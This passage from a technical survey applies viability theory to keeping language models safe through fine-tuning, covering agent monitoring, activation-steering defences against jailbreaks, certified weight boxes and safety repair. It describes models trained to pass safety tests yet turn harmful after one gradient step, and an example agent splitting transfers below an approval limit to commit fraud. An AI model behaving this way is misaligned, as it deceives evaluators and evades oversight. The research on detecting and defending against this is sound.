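The toy margin h = 1 − θ₁θ₂ violates this condition. The models (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a margin of 1. If the next update adds 1 to θ₂, the first model moves to (3, 1), where the margin is −2, and the second moves to (0, 4), where it is still 1. The margin before the update therefore isn't enough to predict the margin after it.

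Real models behave the same way. The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training both started with an attack success rate of 0%, but full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised it to 59.6% in one and 85.7% in the other. Random variation between runs may account for some of the gap, but neither the increases nor the difference between them could be predicted from the starting scores.

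One remedy is to add a score for what is missing. In the toy model, the update lowers the margin by exactly θ₁, so the pair (h, θ₁) determines its own future as long as every update is of this kind. If an update changed θ₁, the state would have to include θ₂ as well, which would return it to its full size. For a language model, the counterpart of θ₁ is the margin's sensitivity to the next update, which a developer could estimate from gradients. But that sensitivity also changes during training, and predicting the change may require more scores.

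Another remedy is to treat whatever the scores leave out as a disturbance. If θ₁ is never above 3, the update lowers the margin by at most 3, and a guaranteed kernel computed with that worst case is valid for every model. This kernel is less precise, however. It excludes (0, 3), which loses nothing in the update, because that model's margin is only 1. In practice the developer would estimate the worst case from past runs, and a new run could exceed it.

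An experiment could test whether a set of scores is adequate:

1. Train several copies of one base model to the same scores by different routes, for example with different amounts and types of safety data.
2. Fine-tune every copy on the same datasets with the same settings, using several random seeds for each.
3. Compare the spread of final scores between copies with the spread between seeds of a single copy.
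4. Repeat this for several updates in a row, since differences may appear only after the second or third.

If the copies differ much more than runs with different seeds do, the scores leave out something that matters. A related test is to predict the next scores from the present ones, with and without the model's earlier scores as inputs. If the earlier scores improve the prediction, the present scores are not a complete state. Matching the copies takes large test sets. On 288 requests, a measured attack success rate of 10% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so two copies that appear to match could easily differ by several points. A reduction that passes is adequate for the updates tested, but models that looked alike might still diverge when fine-tuned on a different kind of dataset.

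### The Agent Viability Framework

Marín and Chaudhary's Agent Viability Framework, from April 2026, also uses a reduced state, but it applies Aubin's theory to AI agents already in operation, such as one that makes bank transfers. The state has seven parts: the frequencies of transaction outcomes and of tool calls, the drift of each from a reference, the disparity in block rates between groups of customers, a stability score and the thresholds in force.

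The framework turns these into margins for drift, fairness and stability, each of which is zero at its limit and at most 1. The Viability Index is their weighted average,

VI = 0.5d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.2d₃,

after limiting each margin to the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the exit time, the framework fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the slope b is negative, the estimate is t* = −VI/b.

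Because the index is an average, it can stay high when one margin is about to fail. In a worked example, an agent that screens loan applications blocks a growing share of applicants from a minority group. After 300 operations the margins are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, the index is 0.760, and the estimated time to exit, t*, is 1,219 operations. But the fairness margin, at 0.376, is on course to reach zero in about 181 operations. Without intervention, the index would still be 0.63 after 500 operations, although the fairness limit would already have been broken. Marín and Chaudhary call t* conservative because it is an upper bound on the exit time when the trend is linear, but a warning based on an upper bound can come too late. They acknowledge that t* is too long in such cases and suggest fitting a line to each margin separately. In the example, a separate limit on the disparity triggers the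 intervention.

In the other example, an agent attempts a fraud by making five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below a $5,000 approval limit. The index stays at about 0.91 throughout, and a separate rule on sequences of actions blocks the fifth transfer. An agent that has made four such transfers can have nearly the same index as one that has made none, although the next transfer would complete a fraud only for the first agent.

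Marín and Chaudhary do not evaluate their framework quantitatively. They work through the equations in two examples with assumed numbers, and leave detection rates, false alarms and comparisons with other systems to future work. They also do not compute a kernel. Their proof that a kernel exists relies on the option to stop, and they assume the stronger claim that the controls can keep a running agent within its limits.

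A developer could apply the same extrapolation to safety scores during fine-tuning, but a straight line would miss a late collapse like the one in the Dolly run on Qwen3-8B. The framework flags a trend as unreliable when a quadratic curve fits it much better than a line, but the collapse may have begun by then.

### Activations as the moving state

Other researchers apply these methods to the model's activations while it generates an answer. Each new token changes the state, but the weights stay fixed.

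Karnik and Bansal (2025) learn a Hamilton-Jacobi value function for this process in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. The exact state is the model's key–value cache, which stores a record of all the tokens so far and grows with every token. They replace it with the latest token's activation vector at layer 20. This is also a reduced state, because two texts could have almost the same vector but different caches, and so continue differently.

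A classifier for offensive language supplies the margin ℓ, and a small network learns the value V from the recursion

V(zₜ) = (1 − γ)ℓ(zₜ) + γ min(ℓ(zₜ), V(zₜ₊₁)).

With γ near 1, V approaches the lowest margin in the rest of the answer. Karnik and Bansal compute V for a model that always picks its most likely token and receives no steering, so V includes no maximum over controls. It therefore predicts whether the answer will become offensive without steering. The viability kernel could be larger than the set of states V classifies as safe, since steering may prevent some of the offensive answers that V predicts.

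On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of unsafe answers and passed 75.0% of safe ones. If 14% of answers are unsafe, as on one of the test sets, about three in five alarms are false. When V is low, the method tries small random changes to the activations and picks the one with the highest V. On prompts that would otherwise have led to unsafe answers, this made 54% to 85% of the answers safe, depending on the model, usually with some loss of coherence.

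*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes BarrierSteer, which uses control barrier functions instead. BarrierSteer learns one or more margins b from activations labelled safe or unsafe. For each token, it considers the changes in activation u that satisfy ∇b·u + αb ≥ 0 and picks the one nearest to the model's own change. This is the same calculation as in the safe gradient flow, with activations in place of parameters. The calculation has a closed-form solution that takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token.

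On Ministral-8B, steering reduced the average success rate of nine types of jailbreak from 51.2% to 0.8%. An attack that adapts to the defence succeeded 19.6% of the time, down from 74%, but it still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. Tran and colleagues report that the method preserves usefulness, and most of their results support this, but Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Their guarantee depends on the learned margins matching the intended safety property, and it applies to activations rather than text. The labels are also coarse, because every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones.

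Neither method shows whether a model will stay safe under further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes both the activations and the rule that takes one activation to the next, so a value function or barrier learned on the original model may be wrong for the fine-tuned one. Anyone who downloads the weights can also run the model without the monitor.

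## Certifying a region of parameters before fine-tuning

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, trained language models such as Llama-3.2-3B to pass standard tests of jailbreak safety, privacy and honesty, but to answer harmful queries, leak data and give dishonest answers after a single gradient step on harmless Alpaca data. Testing a model's answers examines only one point in parameter space, so it can't detect that these models are within one step of the edge of K.

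In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certify a whole region of parameters before anyone proposes an update. This comes closer than any other published work to a viability guarantee for fine-tuning.

### Safe updates and locally invariant domains

Let φ(θ, x, y) score a model's answer to an input x whose right answer is y, with lower scores better. For example, φ could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. An update mechanism M takes the current parameters and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the parameters. It is δ-safe if

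E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′.

The average is over cases from the original task, not over D′. The mechanism need not learn anything from D′.

A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of parameter settings that contains θ and in which every setting has an expected score of at most δ. Given such a set, a trainer can make any training method δ-safe by projecting its result onto T, which means moving it to the nearest point of T, because every point of T meets the requirement. This holds for any data and optimiser, including with malicious examples, mini-batch noise and Adam's rescaling. If the trainer projects after every step, every checkpoint is safe as well.

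Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute their region from the weights. A limit on distance from the aligned model gives the same kind of guarantee, but it depends on a constant that nobody knows for a real model.

In practice T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, and projection clips each parameter to its limits. If the box allows a weight to be between 0.4 and 0.6 and a training step would move it to 0.75, projection sets it to 0.6. Anyone who has the box can check a modified model by comparing each weight with its two limits. But people who download the weights can move them outside the box, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting models.

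The trainer computes a box for each successive task and keeps later updates in the intersection of all the boxes so far. If one box allows a weight to be between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next allows 0.5 to 0.8, the intersection allows 0.5 to 0.6. Every model in the intersection meets every requirement. Viability kernels do not combine this way. The intersection contains the current model, since training never left the earlier boxes and the newest box surrounds that model, but it may leave little room for further learning.

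### Interval bound propagation

A box contains infinitely many models, so testing them one by one is impossible. Interval bound propagation instead computes limits on each neuron's output that hold for all weights in the box.

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.2, and a bias of 0.3 has an output of 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4. If each weight can vary by up to 0.1, the first contributes between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between −0.6 and −0.2, so the output lies between 0.1 and 0.7. If the network then applies a function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), applying the function to 0.1 and 0.7 gives the new limits.

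The next layer multiplies this uncertain output by an uncertain weight. If the weight is between 1.9 and 2.1, the product is between 0.19 and 1.47. For speed, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a matrix formula based on midpoints and radii, which gives a slightly wider range, from 0.13 to 1.47. The whole calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

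The last layer gives a range for each class's score. The method certifies an example if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Every model in the box classifies the certified examples correctly, so the share of examples certified is a lower limit on each model's accuracy over the whole set of examples.

This limit can be far too low, for two reasons. Interval arithmetic treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same neuron. If the neuron's output reaches a later layer by two paths that cancel, the true result is always 0, but the computed range is −0.6 to 0.6. The method also considers the worst model for each example separately. Suppose only a bias b can vary, between −1 and 1, and the model classifies example A correctly when b > −0.5 and example B correctly when b < 0.5. Every model in the box gets at least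 one example right, so the accuracy is never below 50%, but the method certifies neither example and reports 0%.

### Searching for a large box

A box that contains only θ is valid but useless, so the search looks for a large one. It maximises

size(T) + λ(δ − average upper limit on φ)

by changing the sides of the box, while a second set of steps adjusts the multiplier λ. If the average exceeds δ, λ rises and the search has to shrink the box. When there is room to spare, λ falls and the box can grow. This is a primal-dual method. It needs gradients, and accuracy has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the right answer instead.

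The search can end on a box that breaks the requirement, so a final calculation recomputes the worst-case score using the real accuracy. Only this calculation counts as the certificate. A poor search may produce a smaller box than necessary, but it cannot by itself make an invalid box pass.

The largest box is not always the most useful. In the toy model with margin h = 1 − θ₁θ₂, a box with |θ₁| ≤ a and |θ₂| ≤ b is safe exactly when ab ≤ 1. Its area is 4ab, so the boxes with a = b = 1 and with a = 10, b = 0.1 both have the maximum safe area of 4. If a new task requires θ₁ = 3, only the second box contains a solution.

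In a real search, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues likewise found that the box was still growing after 1,000 iterations, but that the boxes allowing the best performance on the next task had appeared early. They attribute this to the search widening the limits on weights that hardly matter while leaving the limits on the most important weights almost fixed. They therefore save boxes at intervals, so the trainer can later project the weights onto the nearest box or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

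Knowing something about the next task helps more. In one test on handwritten digits, an ordinary box allowed 20% accuracy on the second task. Using the first task's data to choose which weights to freeze raised this to 39% at best. With a small sample from the second task, freezing 82.5% of the weights and leaving those that mattered most to that task room to change gave 73%. Freezing 95% of the weights gave less than 10% accuracy. If the sample is unrepresentative, the model may learn less, but the safety guarantee still holds.

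Boxes fit some safe sets poorly. Suppose a model is safe as long as it moves no further than w along one direction that involves every parameter equally. The largest box inside this safe set is a cube whose corners are at distance w from the centre. The model could safely move any distance at right angles to the dangerous direction, but staying inside the box limits it to w. Rotating the coordinates first might help, as it did when Kim and colleagues froze parts of Llama-2.

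### InterContiNet

Keeping weights in certified intervals is an older idea. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which gives each weight an interval with a centre and a radius. Together, the intervals form a box. For each new task, the method first trains the centres, keeping them inside the previous box. It then starts from the largest radii that fit in that box and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. Each box lies inside the one before, so the guarantee for a task still holds after training on later ones. In a test on pictures of clothing, the first task's accuracy was 95.3% and the fraction was 95%, which guaranteed an accuracy of about 90.5% on that task throughout later training.

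The guarantee can be very pessimistic. With a fraction of only 5%, accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90% through all the later tasks.

InterContiNet stops at the first box that passes, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a large one. They report that InterContiNet's boxes tend to collapse and that the learning rates in its published settings range from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they compute their guarantees on the training set, so accuracy on new cases could fall below the limit.

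### From a sample to the whole distribution

The definition of a δ-safe update concerns the expected score over all cases, but a certificate uses only a sample. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality covers the difference. With probability at least 1 − β, the expected score is at most the average over N independent cases plus

√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

With 1,000 held-out cases and 99% confidence, the correction is √(4.605/2000) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% therefore requires a worst-case rate of at most 5.2% on the sample. The correction is 15.2 points with 100 cases and 1.5 points with 10,000.

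A single correction for sampling error can cover every model in the box, because interval bound propagation gives each example one worst-case score for the whole box and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of those scores. The trainer can then make any number of updates inside the box without collecting more test data.

This works only if the box does not depend on the sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the evaluation data as held out during training, but their pseudocode passes the same sample to both training and the box search. Even if training never used the sample, the search fits the box to it over hundreds of iterations. The resulting certificate is valid for the sample itself, but the 4.8-point correction does not extend it to new cases.

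Such reuse can have a large effect. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer who tests 100 updated models, all slightly worse than the permitted limit, and releases any that passes a test with a 5% error rate. The developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the 100 models reduced this to 3.0%. The effect would probably be smaller for boxes from a single search, because they are similar to one another, whereas the simulated models were independent.

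The trainer can fix this by certifying the finished box on a fresh sample. In the language experiments, the search saves a box every 20 iterations for up to 700 iterations, so there are up to 35 boxes. If the trainer may later choose any of them, each box's certificate needs a failure probability of 1%/35, which raises the correction for 1,000 cases from 4.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

Fresh data can be scarce. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 certification cases per class, and every proposed update failed certification, including some that seemed to improve average accuracy. Their method tests finished models and keeps the old one when the evidence is too weak, so trying again after a failure requires new data or a testing plan fixed in advance.

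A certificate based on sampled requests depends on the distribution they were drawn from, however large the sample. A certificate for typical requests therefore gives little assurance against someone who searches for the one request that defeats the model.

### What the experiments certified

| Experiment | Weights inside the box | Certified property |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | A whole small network | Accuracy on earlier pairs of digits |
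| Split-CIFAR10 | The classifier at the end of an image network | Accuracy on earlier pairs of image classes |
| Hate speech | One linear layer on frozen embeddings | Balanced accuracy on the first dataset |
| Sentiment | One linear layer on frozen embeddings | Balanced accuracy on English text |

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network has two convolutional layers with eight channels each and a final dense layer. In the easiest version, the model is given the digit's pair as input, and every method designed to prevent forgetting worked well. In the harder versions, the model must classify a digit as odd or even, or identify it among all the digits seen so far. Accuracy on these versions fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method remained competitive with methods that give no guarantee.

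Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet. The box search took 13 of the 43 seconds, slightly less than half of the extra time over ordinary training.

For Split-CIFAR10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first task and then retrained only the end of it. The retrained part was the last linear layer according to the main text, but a small network on top of ResNet's output according to the appendix. In the version that asks whether a picture shows an animal, their method was more accurate than the others, but its certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the other methods reached.

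The language experiments used embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. For hate speech, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of each of five models, using Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. They then computed a box and retrained the classifier within it on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The certificates often guaranteed substantial accuracy on Jigsaw, though this sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. The researchers got similar results when they retrained an English sentiment classifier on other languages.

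The requirement here was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so each example from the rarer class counts for more. If 100 of 1,000 comments are hateful, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 8.0 points, compared with 4.8 for ordinary accuracy.

None of these experiments certified a whole language model. A linear layer that turns 3,072 numbers into two scores has 6,146 parameters, while the model that produces the embeddings has billions. The property they certified was accuracy at labelling text, which is different from refusing harmful requests.

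### Why interval bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic is easiest for the linear layers. Their inputs are fixed, so the limits on each score are exact, and the only error comes from choosing a separate worst model for each example.

In a deeper network, the errors multiply from layer to layer. Suppose every neuron has 4,096 inputs and every weight is either 1/64 or −1/64. If each input is uncertain by r, in the worst case all 4,096 errors add up and the output is uncertain by 64r, whereas independent random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and leave an error of about r. After three such layers, the worst-case interval is 262,144 times as wide. Early weights can therefore move only a tiny amount before the certificate fails, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers may become effectively frozen.

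Language models are harder to certify. Attention multiplies uncertain activations by one another, and common activation functions such as GELU are not monotonic, so applying them only to the two limits isn't enough to bound their outputs. The model also feeds each token it generates back into itself, so a certificate for whole answers would have to cover every continuation that any model in the box might produce.

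### The box and the viability kernel

If the certificate is correct, the box is an inner approximation of K. Projection makes the box invariant. At a face of the box, the gradient step may point outwards, but projection removes the outward component, so the modified process satisfies Nagumo's condition.

The box is constructed without using any training dynamics, so it is not a viability kernel. Changing the optimiser or the new task would change the trajectories but not the box. This makes the guarantee general, but it also means that the guarantee does not determine whether training can succeed. If the box contains a model that performs the new task well enough, the straight line from the current model to that one stays in the box. A trainer who could move the weights freely could follow this line safely, but gradient descent might not follow it. If the box contains no such model, the task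 may still be learnable through a part of K outside the box.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) extend the method to reinforcement learning in *SafeAdapt* and note the same limitation. Their agents move around small grids with known dangers, such as holes in the ice. The certificate covers every state in which some action is unsafe, so it needs no correction for sampling. In each of these states, the total probability of the safe actions must exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of them. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means at least one has a probability above 1/3 and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3. An agent that always takes its most likely action will then choose a safe one.

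The table shows the results after the researchers moved the holes and retrained the agent. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

| Method | Dangerous states handled safely, old layout | Safe journeys, old layout | Success, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
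| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On larger grids, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old layout but did slightly worse on the new one. The method requires a complete list of dangerous states, and no complete list of dangerous prompts exists for a language model.

### Certificates that include training

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, start from the dynamics instead. They apply the forward calculation of Sosnin and colleagues to a given training algorithm, allowing up to k of its training examples to be replaced. This needs no projection, but it covers only that algorithm and those replacements. They aim to bound the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The certificates from held-out cases require the regions to be fixed before anyone looks at those cases. The language experiments again train only a classifier on top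 of each model, and the bounds loosen with depth.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, studied LoRA runs on language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Instead of certifying a region, they estimate the probability that a particular run will make the model forget a particular fact. The fact's margin is the difference in log-probability between the right answer and its strongest rival. A reference run shows how close the margin comes to a boundary just above zero, and repeated runs with small changes to the parameters show how sensitive it is. If a is the smallest distance to the boundary and R measures how much the sensitivity changes during training, the bound for d = a − R > 0 is

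exp(−d²/(2(V + cd/3))).

V is an estimate of the variance that mini-batch order adds to the margin, and c is an upper limit on the effect of any one step. With a = 1 and V = c = 0.05, the bound is 0.6% for R = 0.2 and 24% for R = 0.6. Su and Zhang certify a fact if the bound is below 5%.

They then tested these predictions on new runs, most of them 40 steps long. The full bound held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed. A simpler version that ignored R failed in 14 of them, and all 34 facts for which it failed had R ≥ a. The mathematics covers only a linear approximation of the margin, so the evidence for the real model is experimental. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times as large as any for which Su and Zhang had checked the approximation. Calculating the bound also requires having the fine-tuning data in advance, so a developer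 could use it before a planned run but not to cover fine-tuning by later users.

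## Restoring safety after it has been lost

Under the definition of the viability kernel, a trajectory fails as soon as it leaves K, even if it returns a moment later. This makes sense for a car that hits a wall, but if a language model stops refusing harmful requests, a developer can train it to refuse them again. The developer then needs to know whether the model can return to K, how long it will be unsafe and what the return will require.

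### Measuring a temporary violation

A model that has left K can return if it is in the capture basin of K. For a lasting repair, the developer should aim for the viability kernel, because a model that enters K at a point outside the kernel must eventually leave again.

In 1997 Doyen and Saint-Pierre proposed a measure of temporary violations in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*. The minimal time of crisis is the least total time that a trajectory from a given state must spend outside K:

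C(x₀) = inf over controls of ∫ 1[x(t) ∉ K] dt,

where the indicator 1[…] is 1 when the state is outside K and 0 otherwise. C is zero on the viability kernel, and infinite if every trajectory spends unlimited time outside K.

Doyen and Saint-Pierre proved that finding C is a viability problem with one extra variable, y. This variable is a budget of time outside K, which falls at rate 1 while the system is outside K and stays constant while it is inside. If the system starts at x, the budget can stay non-negative forever exactly when its starting value is at least C(x).

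The trajectory that spends the least time outside K may not be the one that reaches the kernel soonest. *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two aims in a predator-prey model. For example, one repair might take a model out of K immediately and into the kernel three days later. Another might keep it in K for five days, then outside for one day before it reaches the kernel. The second repair takes three days longer, but its time of crisis is one day instead of three.

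*The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience* (Martin, 2004) uses such costs to measure how well a system withstands a disturbance. The cost is zero if the system never leaves K and infinite if it has not returned to K by a chosen deadline. Resilience is 1 divided by the lowest achievable cost after the worst anticipated disturbance.

Suppose a model must have a safety margin h of at least 0 at the end of each training round. Each round of task training lowers the margin by 3, and repair then raises it by up to 4, or by only 2 if the margin was below −6 at the start of the round. A model at −3 needs three rounds to get back to 0, while a model at −7 never gets back. The table shows what happens if a bad dataset can suddenly lower the margin by up to 8.

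| Margin before | Worst margin after | Time of crisis, in rounds | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 5 | −3 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | −7 | Infinite | 0 |

All three models start in the viability kernel, which assumes no such disturbance, but only the first two can recover from it.

Martin's example is another lake polluted by phosphorus from farms. In one version, the lake always recovers if farmers reduce their phosphorus input as fast as permitted and then keep it at the lowest profitable level. In another version, where the lake loses phosphorus more slowly, most of the plotted trajectories end in permanent pollution. Martin also considers a cost function that allows farmers to lose money for a while. The best policy then cuts the input below the profitable level to speed up recovery, and raises it again later. Similarly, a developer could accept worse task performance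 while restoring a model's safety.

When the dynamics are random, *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines resilience as the highest achievable probability of reaching the stochastic viability kernel by a deadline.

### Faster repair of a once-aligned model

Huang and colleagues predict that a model is easier to align the second time. The prediction comes from the driving force in their theory. In the simplest version, one step with learning rate η changes the probability p of an aligned answer by

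Δp = ηp(1 − p)[Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)qᵢ − pΣaᵢ² + (1 − p)Σbᵢ²].

As before, aᵢ and bᵢ are the token probabilities within the model's aligned and non-aligned answers, and qᵢ are those in the training data. The first sum is the driving force, and the rest is the rebound force. The driving force is large when the model's aligned answers already resemble the training data, even if the model rarely gives them.

Two models that score the same on a test of refusal rates can initially recover safety at different speeds. Suppose each model refuses 10% of harmful requests, and every refusal in the repair data begins with "Sorry". The first model has never had safety training, and its refusals are spread evenly over five opening words, one of which is "Sorry". The second has lost its safety training, but 80% of its remaining refusals still begin with "Sorry", and the rest are spread evenly over the other four words.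 If both models' non-aligned answers are spread evenly over ten other opening words, the bracket is 0.27 for the first model and 0.825 for the second, so the second initially recovers about three times as fast.

To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base models on safe answers, then on unsafe ones, then on safe ones again. The first stage lasted between 128 and 1,024 steps. The third stage started from a checkpoint whose rate of safe answers was within half a percentage point of the original model's. Safety disappeared quickly in the second stage regardless of how long the first had been, but it returned faster in the third stage when the first had been longer. The same pattern appeared in experiments with emergent misalignment and with positive or negative film reviews.

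They also measured traces of the first stage just before the third. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safe answers was −1.376 in the original model, −1.152 with a 128-step first stage and −1.041 with a 1,024-step one. The safe answers' tokens were about 40% more probable with the longest first stage than in the original model, even though safe behaviour was back at its original rate. Some of this gap could come from the second stage, which the original model did not go through. The 12% difference in token probability between the shortest and longest first stages is better evidence of a lasting trace.

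The safe answers all came from one other model, Qwen3-8B, so some of the faster relearning may reflect familiarity with its style. The second stage also used openly unsafe answers, so this experiment does not measure recovery after harmless fine-tuning.

### What survives when refusal weakens

Cao and colleagues looked for traces of safety training after harmless fine-tuning. For each of eight aligned chat models, they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the model's internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. They then applied these probes, without retraining, to 138 fine-tuned versions of the models. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

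The table gives the median separation between harmful and harmless requests, as a share of the separation in the aligned model.

| Where the probe reads | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (rank correlation −0.87).

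This result is evidence against the idea that harmless fine-tuning makes models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. It is weaker evidence that safety is suppressed rather than erased, because a probe can find information that the model does not use, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also note that the distinction is already present in base models, which have had no safety training. The surviving distinction may therefore come from pretraining, while its link to refusal, which alignment training strengthened, may be gone.

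The information does not fully survive either. When refusal had weakened, new probes trained on the fine-tuned models recovered only 67% of the original separation at the last token before the answer. On requests from other sources, the original probes kept a median of 84% of their separation even at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the surviving information could help restore refusal.

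The speed of relearning is a better test because it allows comparison with a model that never had the training. Huang and colleagues' results on that test favour suppression, at least for short supervised training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) also supports suppression. Its method obtains a safe version of a post-trained model from the model itself and uses its internal representation to restore safety. A model that complies with harmful requests is outside K either way, but the distinction affects how hard it is to bring back.

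### How much data a repair needs

Restoring safety can take very little training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired fine-tuned models with a single example, which paired a question about bypassing security checks with a refusal. They selected it from 256 candidates and trained on it ten times. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for models trained on harmless dialogue summaries (SamSum) or on harmful examples.

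| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SamSum | 1.5 | 30.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, SamSum | 23.6 | 45.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SamSum | 12.1 | 33.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 100 harmful examples | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 100 harmful examples | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

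Repair lowered the score on the SamSum task by at most 0.3 points. If K allows an attack success rate of up to 10%, repair returns Llama to K after fine-tuning on SamSum but leaves Qwen just outside. Mistral started outside K and remains there.

The main evaluation does not measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured both over-refusal and attack success in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models on three tasks in succession, with 5,000 examples per task, and used replay, mixing the same 500 safety examples into every round. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers.

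They compared two ways of using these examples. Supervised replay trains the model to give the supplied answers, while distillation trains it to match the original model's raw scores for each token. On Mistral-7B, supervised replay lowered the average attack success rate by 51.1 percentage points relative to the original model, but raised over-refusal on a difficult test by 53.4 points. Distillation lowered attack success by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Task scores were similar, so a developer who checked only attacks and task performance would probably have chosen supervised replay and missed the increase in over-refusal.

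The better method depends on the original model. Distillation suits a developer who is satisfied with that model's behaviour and wants to preserve it. If the original model is outside K, imitating it is unlikely to help much, and supervised replay can move the model further than distillation can.

Replay made up 9% of the data in these runs, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test other amounts. *Unforgotten Safety* cites earlier work in which up to 5% was enough and larger shares could cause over-refusal. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also reports that adding more safety examples does not always improve safety.

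The choice of examples may matter more than their number. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model generate safety examples and corrects its unsafe answers. The corrected examples helped most, perhaps because they lie where the model's safety is weakest. Variety also helps. Huang and colleagues trained models on sets of refusals that ranged from one fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. The models started equally safe, but those trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster under further fine-tuning, even on the harmless Alpaca set. A repair that uses a single refusal may therefore wear off sooner. Zhang and colleagues' results in the table cover only one cycle of damage and repair, so they don't test this.

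### When to repair

A developer who repairs a model between rounds of fine-tuning is following a control policy. As in the earlier example, the policy can continue indefinitely only if each repair restores at least as much of the safety margin as a round can remove in the worst case.

Safety may not decline at a steady rate during further fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes models that were trained for safety and then fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. As the number of examples grew, harm rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. This is a reason to repair a model before the steep rise, but where that rise occurs probably depends on the model, data and learning rate.

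Cao and colleagues' probe might give an earlier warning than refusal tests. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer had halved by step 25 of 200, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of the 22 points it would eventually gain. Reading the probe takes one pass through the model per request, with no answer to generate or judge. The developer would have to set the warning threshold separately for each model, because the same reading can occur with very different rates of compliance.

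Repair after training also has an advantage over prevention because it can start from wherever training ended, without controlling the path. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that defences applied before or during fine-tuning weakened quickly as training settings became more aggressive, while Antidote, which removes harmful parameters afterwards, remained stable. However, in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Antidote repaired the model only partly, reducing attack success from 15.4% to 10.8%.

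### When repair is not enough

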